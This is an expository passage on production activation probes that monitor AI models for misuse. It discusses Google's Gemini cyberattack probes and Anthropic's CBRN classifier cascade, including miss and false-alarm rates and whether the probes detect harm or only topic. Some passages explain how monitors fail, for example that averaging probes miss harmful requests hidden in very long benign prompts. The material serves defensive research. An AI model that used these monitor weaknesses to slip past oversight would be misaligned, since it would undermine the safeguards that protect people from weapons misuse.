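In January 2026, Google and Anthropic both reported on probes built for their products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts were up to a million tokens long and contained a harmful request among large amounts of harmless code.

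| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

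Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens can far outnumber the harmful ones. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and 900,000 tokens of harmless code each score −1, the average is −0.9993. Using only the highest-scoring tokens can cause false alarms, because a few of the hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens will probably score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues compromised by computing a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and taking the highest. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

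Because attacks are rare, the researchers set thresholds using a measure that weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Even so, the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 12% of the probe's alerts would be real attacks. The researchers therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on this work.

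*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that monitors exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the model's activations scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. Their final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

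A flag rate of 0.05% means false alarms are rare, but we can't tell from it how many of the 50 flags were correct. The probe is also only the first stage. If it were used alone, at the threshold for passing exchanges to the next stage, it would flag about as large a share of traffic as the monitor in the worked example.

### What a useful monitor adds to a claim about representation

Real traffic is more varied than any benchmark, so a probe that works on it probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one dataset. But a company has no reason to care whether its probe detects harmfulness or something that reliably accompanies it, such as a topic. In an earlier version of the Anthropic experiments, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, which suggests that it reacted partly to the subject. Its training labels also came from another classifier, so it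 learned to predict a model's output, as toxicity probes trained on Perspective's scores do.

The probe seemed to use information that the separate classifiers missed. On attempts to get past the safeguards, its scores agreed less with a small separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and the small classifier's scores also caught more of these attempts than either score alone. This is some evidence that certain information is easier to use from the activations than from the text, although the researchers chose the weights using the test data.

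A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the model represents. Google's averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks, but another probe on the same model's activations caught 97%, so the failure came from how the first probe was pooled and trained. Likewise, if only one message in a thousand is toxic, a toxicity probe may separate toxic from non-toxic messages well even when 98% of its alerts are false.

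Google's tests on harmless cybersecurity questions are the most informative production result about representation. Experts chose questions that resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a past breach or check code for weaknesses. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of these and 91% of the short attacks, so it can't have been detecting only the topic of cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues had included similar harmless questions in its training data, so it may have learned how such questions are usually worded. A comparable test for toxicity would use angry or profane messages that insult no one, along with polite messages that are insulting.
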